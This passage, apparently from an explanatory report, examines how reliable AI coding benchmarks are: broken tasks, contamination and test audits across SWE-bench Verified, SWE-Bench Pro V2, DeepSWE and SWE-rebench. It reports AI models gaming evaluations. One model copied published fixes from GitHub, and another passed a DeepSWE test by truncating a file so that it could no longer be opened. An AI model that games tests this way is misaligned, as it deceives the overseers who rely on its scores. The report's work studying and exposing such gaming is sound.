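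OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which investigator agents and engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, and the engineers, five per task, found 249. As in SWE-bench Verified, some tests were too strict or too loose, and some requests were incomplete or misleading. OpenAI attributes these faults to the source of the tasks, because developers write issues and tests to work with each other, not to evaluate someone outside the project.

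The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that audits had flagged. When an engineer changed a request, a second engineer who had never seen the original task or its solution had to solve it from the new text alone. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

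This affected 480 of the original tasks (66%), more than twice OpenAI's estimate of 30%, but the two figures cover different kinds of fault. In 247 of the 480, the only fault was in the grading software or the container, and another 21 were miscellaneous cases. The remaining 212, or 29% of the original tasks, had a fault in the request or its tests, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

Dan and colleagues also cut off internet access. One frontier model had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those when the team blocked GitHub. Losing those 114 tasks lowered its score by almost 16 points, more than any of the losses from disguising the projects.

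The best systems now solve nearly all of V2. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 99.1%, Kimi K3 97.5% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, while the weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2%. A "Hard" subset of 51 tasks separates them better, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%, although a single task changes a score by about two points.

Dan and colleagues acknowledge that they can prevent models from looking up a fix but not from remembering it, since the public fixes are older than the models. One of their results suggests that memory had not helped much on the original version. They examined 27 tasks whose requests they had repaired. On the old version, every system they tried had failed the same 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. If the systems had remembered the fixes, some would probably have passed before the repair. However, this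 evidence is one-sided, because an audit that looks for failures is less likely to flag tasks that systems had solved from memory.

### Newly written tasks

Another way to limit contamination is to write tasks whose solutions have never been published. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, the solutions were never merged into the projects, agents work without internet access, and hand-written checks test behaviour rather than a particular implementation. Most of the projects supply only one task, so a model gains little from knowing one project well. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk on DeepSWE, Artificial Analysis now uses it instead of SWE-Bench Pro in its ranking of coding agents.

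Scores there still leave room for improvement. LLM Reference, a site that tracks published results, lists scores of about 74% from September and November 2026, though these may not be the highest. In May, VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had solved 39% of SWE-Bench Pro and none of DeepSWE, and suggested that contamination may have inflated such models' scores. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average, according to Mehta and colleagues, so a small model may fail its tasks for lack of skill.

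New tasks do not guarantee good tests. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined patches that had passed the tests in five benchmarks. For each patch, one agent wrote new tests of the requested behaviour and kept only those that the reference solution passed. A second agent discarded tests that went beyond the request. The researchers counted a patch as wrong if it failed any remaining test.

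| Benchmark | Passing patches examined | Wrong | Resolve rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (original) | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

In one DeepSWE task, a test checks that a compressed file is smaller than another. A model passed it by cutting the end off a valid file, which made the file impossible to open.

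The corrected rates probably underestimate skill, because Yao and colleagues searched for wrong patches that had passed but not for correct ones that had failed. The number of patches judged wrong also depends on the method. A version of the audit that uses fewer resources, by reusing tests from one patch on others, rejected 64% of the DeepSWE patches, but the full audit confirmed only half of those rejections.

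The audit by Yao and colleagues catches weak tests, but contamination can make a benchmark look better on it. They keep only new tests that the original fix passes, so a patch that a model copied from memory would pass them all. SWE-bench Verified's fixes are also short, which leaves less to get wrong. Its low figure therefore doesn't show that its scores are the most trustworthy.

DeepSWE also has only 113 tasks, so a score of 74% has a sampling error of about four points. Datacurve sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in which skills the benchmark rewards. Yao and colleagues had access to the reference solutions, so these could also end up in future training sets. OpenAI wants more benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Keeping such tasks private would protect them for longer, but it would also prevent outside audits, which exposed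 many of the faults described here.

### Dated tasks and excluded tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues continually collect new, dated tasks from GitHub for SWE-rebench, so that they can test a model on problems that are newer than the model. They also run every model themselves, with the same simple harness and prompts, which removes two further distortions. Teams often tune their harnesses on SWE-bench tasks, and some report the best of several runs as if it were a single attempt.

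Using only tasks newer than a model's training data prevents it from having seen the fix, but the tasks are still mined, with the usual unclear issues and ill-fitting tests. The sets are also small, and their difficulty changes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini solved 17% of the 110 newer tasks and 47% of SWE-bench Verified, but it is unclear from these scores how much of the gap is due to contamination, because the newer tasks may be harder.

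Some laboratories keep the old benchmarks but leave out suspicious tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues note that for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged tasks from its headline scores. This addresses the problem directly, but each laboratory decides what counts as a sign, and the flagged tasks may differ from model to model, so two such scores may rest on different tasks.

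Benchmark scores depend on the test settings as well as the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 51.4% of the original SWE-Bench Pro in Yao and colleagues' runs and 95.5% of V2 in Dan and colleagues' runs. Dan and colleagues had repaired the tasks, but they also used a different harness and let the model reason for longer, so neither score alone measures the model's ability.

### What this means for comparing training data

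A comparison of two training sets can still be valid when the base model is contaminated. If both students start from the same model, they share the same memorized data, and any constant advantage from it cancels out in the difference between their scores.

The advantage may not stay constant, however. Reinforcement learning on mined tasks with unfair tests rewards attempts that happen to match the developers' unstated choices, and a model that has read the project's later code will match them more often. Such training could teach the model to rely on its memory, which would help on a benchmark of old GitHub fixes but not on new software. Newly injected bugs usually have no published fix to remember, so the benchmark could overstate the value of mined tasks relative to them. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by scoring both students on original and disguised projects.

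Memorization also shrinks the measured difference between training datasets. If the base model has already memorized the answers to many tasks, models trained from it on either dataset will solve them, and only the remaining tasks can show which dataset is better. Models lost 6 to 14 points on disguised projects, which is more than most of the gaps between kinds of training task, often one or two points.

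As Yang and colleagues suspected, a benchmark made of mined bug fixes may favour training tasks with a similar format, even without contamination.

Mehta and colleagues' results point the same way. Their model, trained on expert-written tasks, gained less than half as many points on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are mined, as on DeepSWE, whose tasks are newly written. The model started with a higher score on SWE-Bench Pro and so had less room to improve, which explains part of the gap. As a share of the tasks it had initially failed, the improvement was 12% on SWE-Bench Pro and 18% on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE tasks are also longer, which may explain some of the remaining difference.
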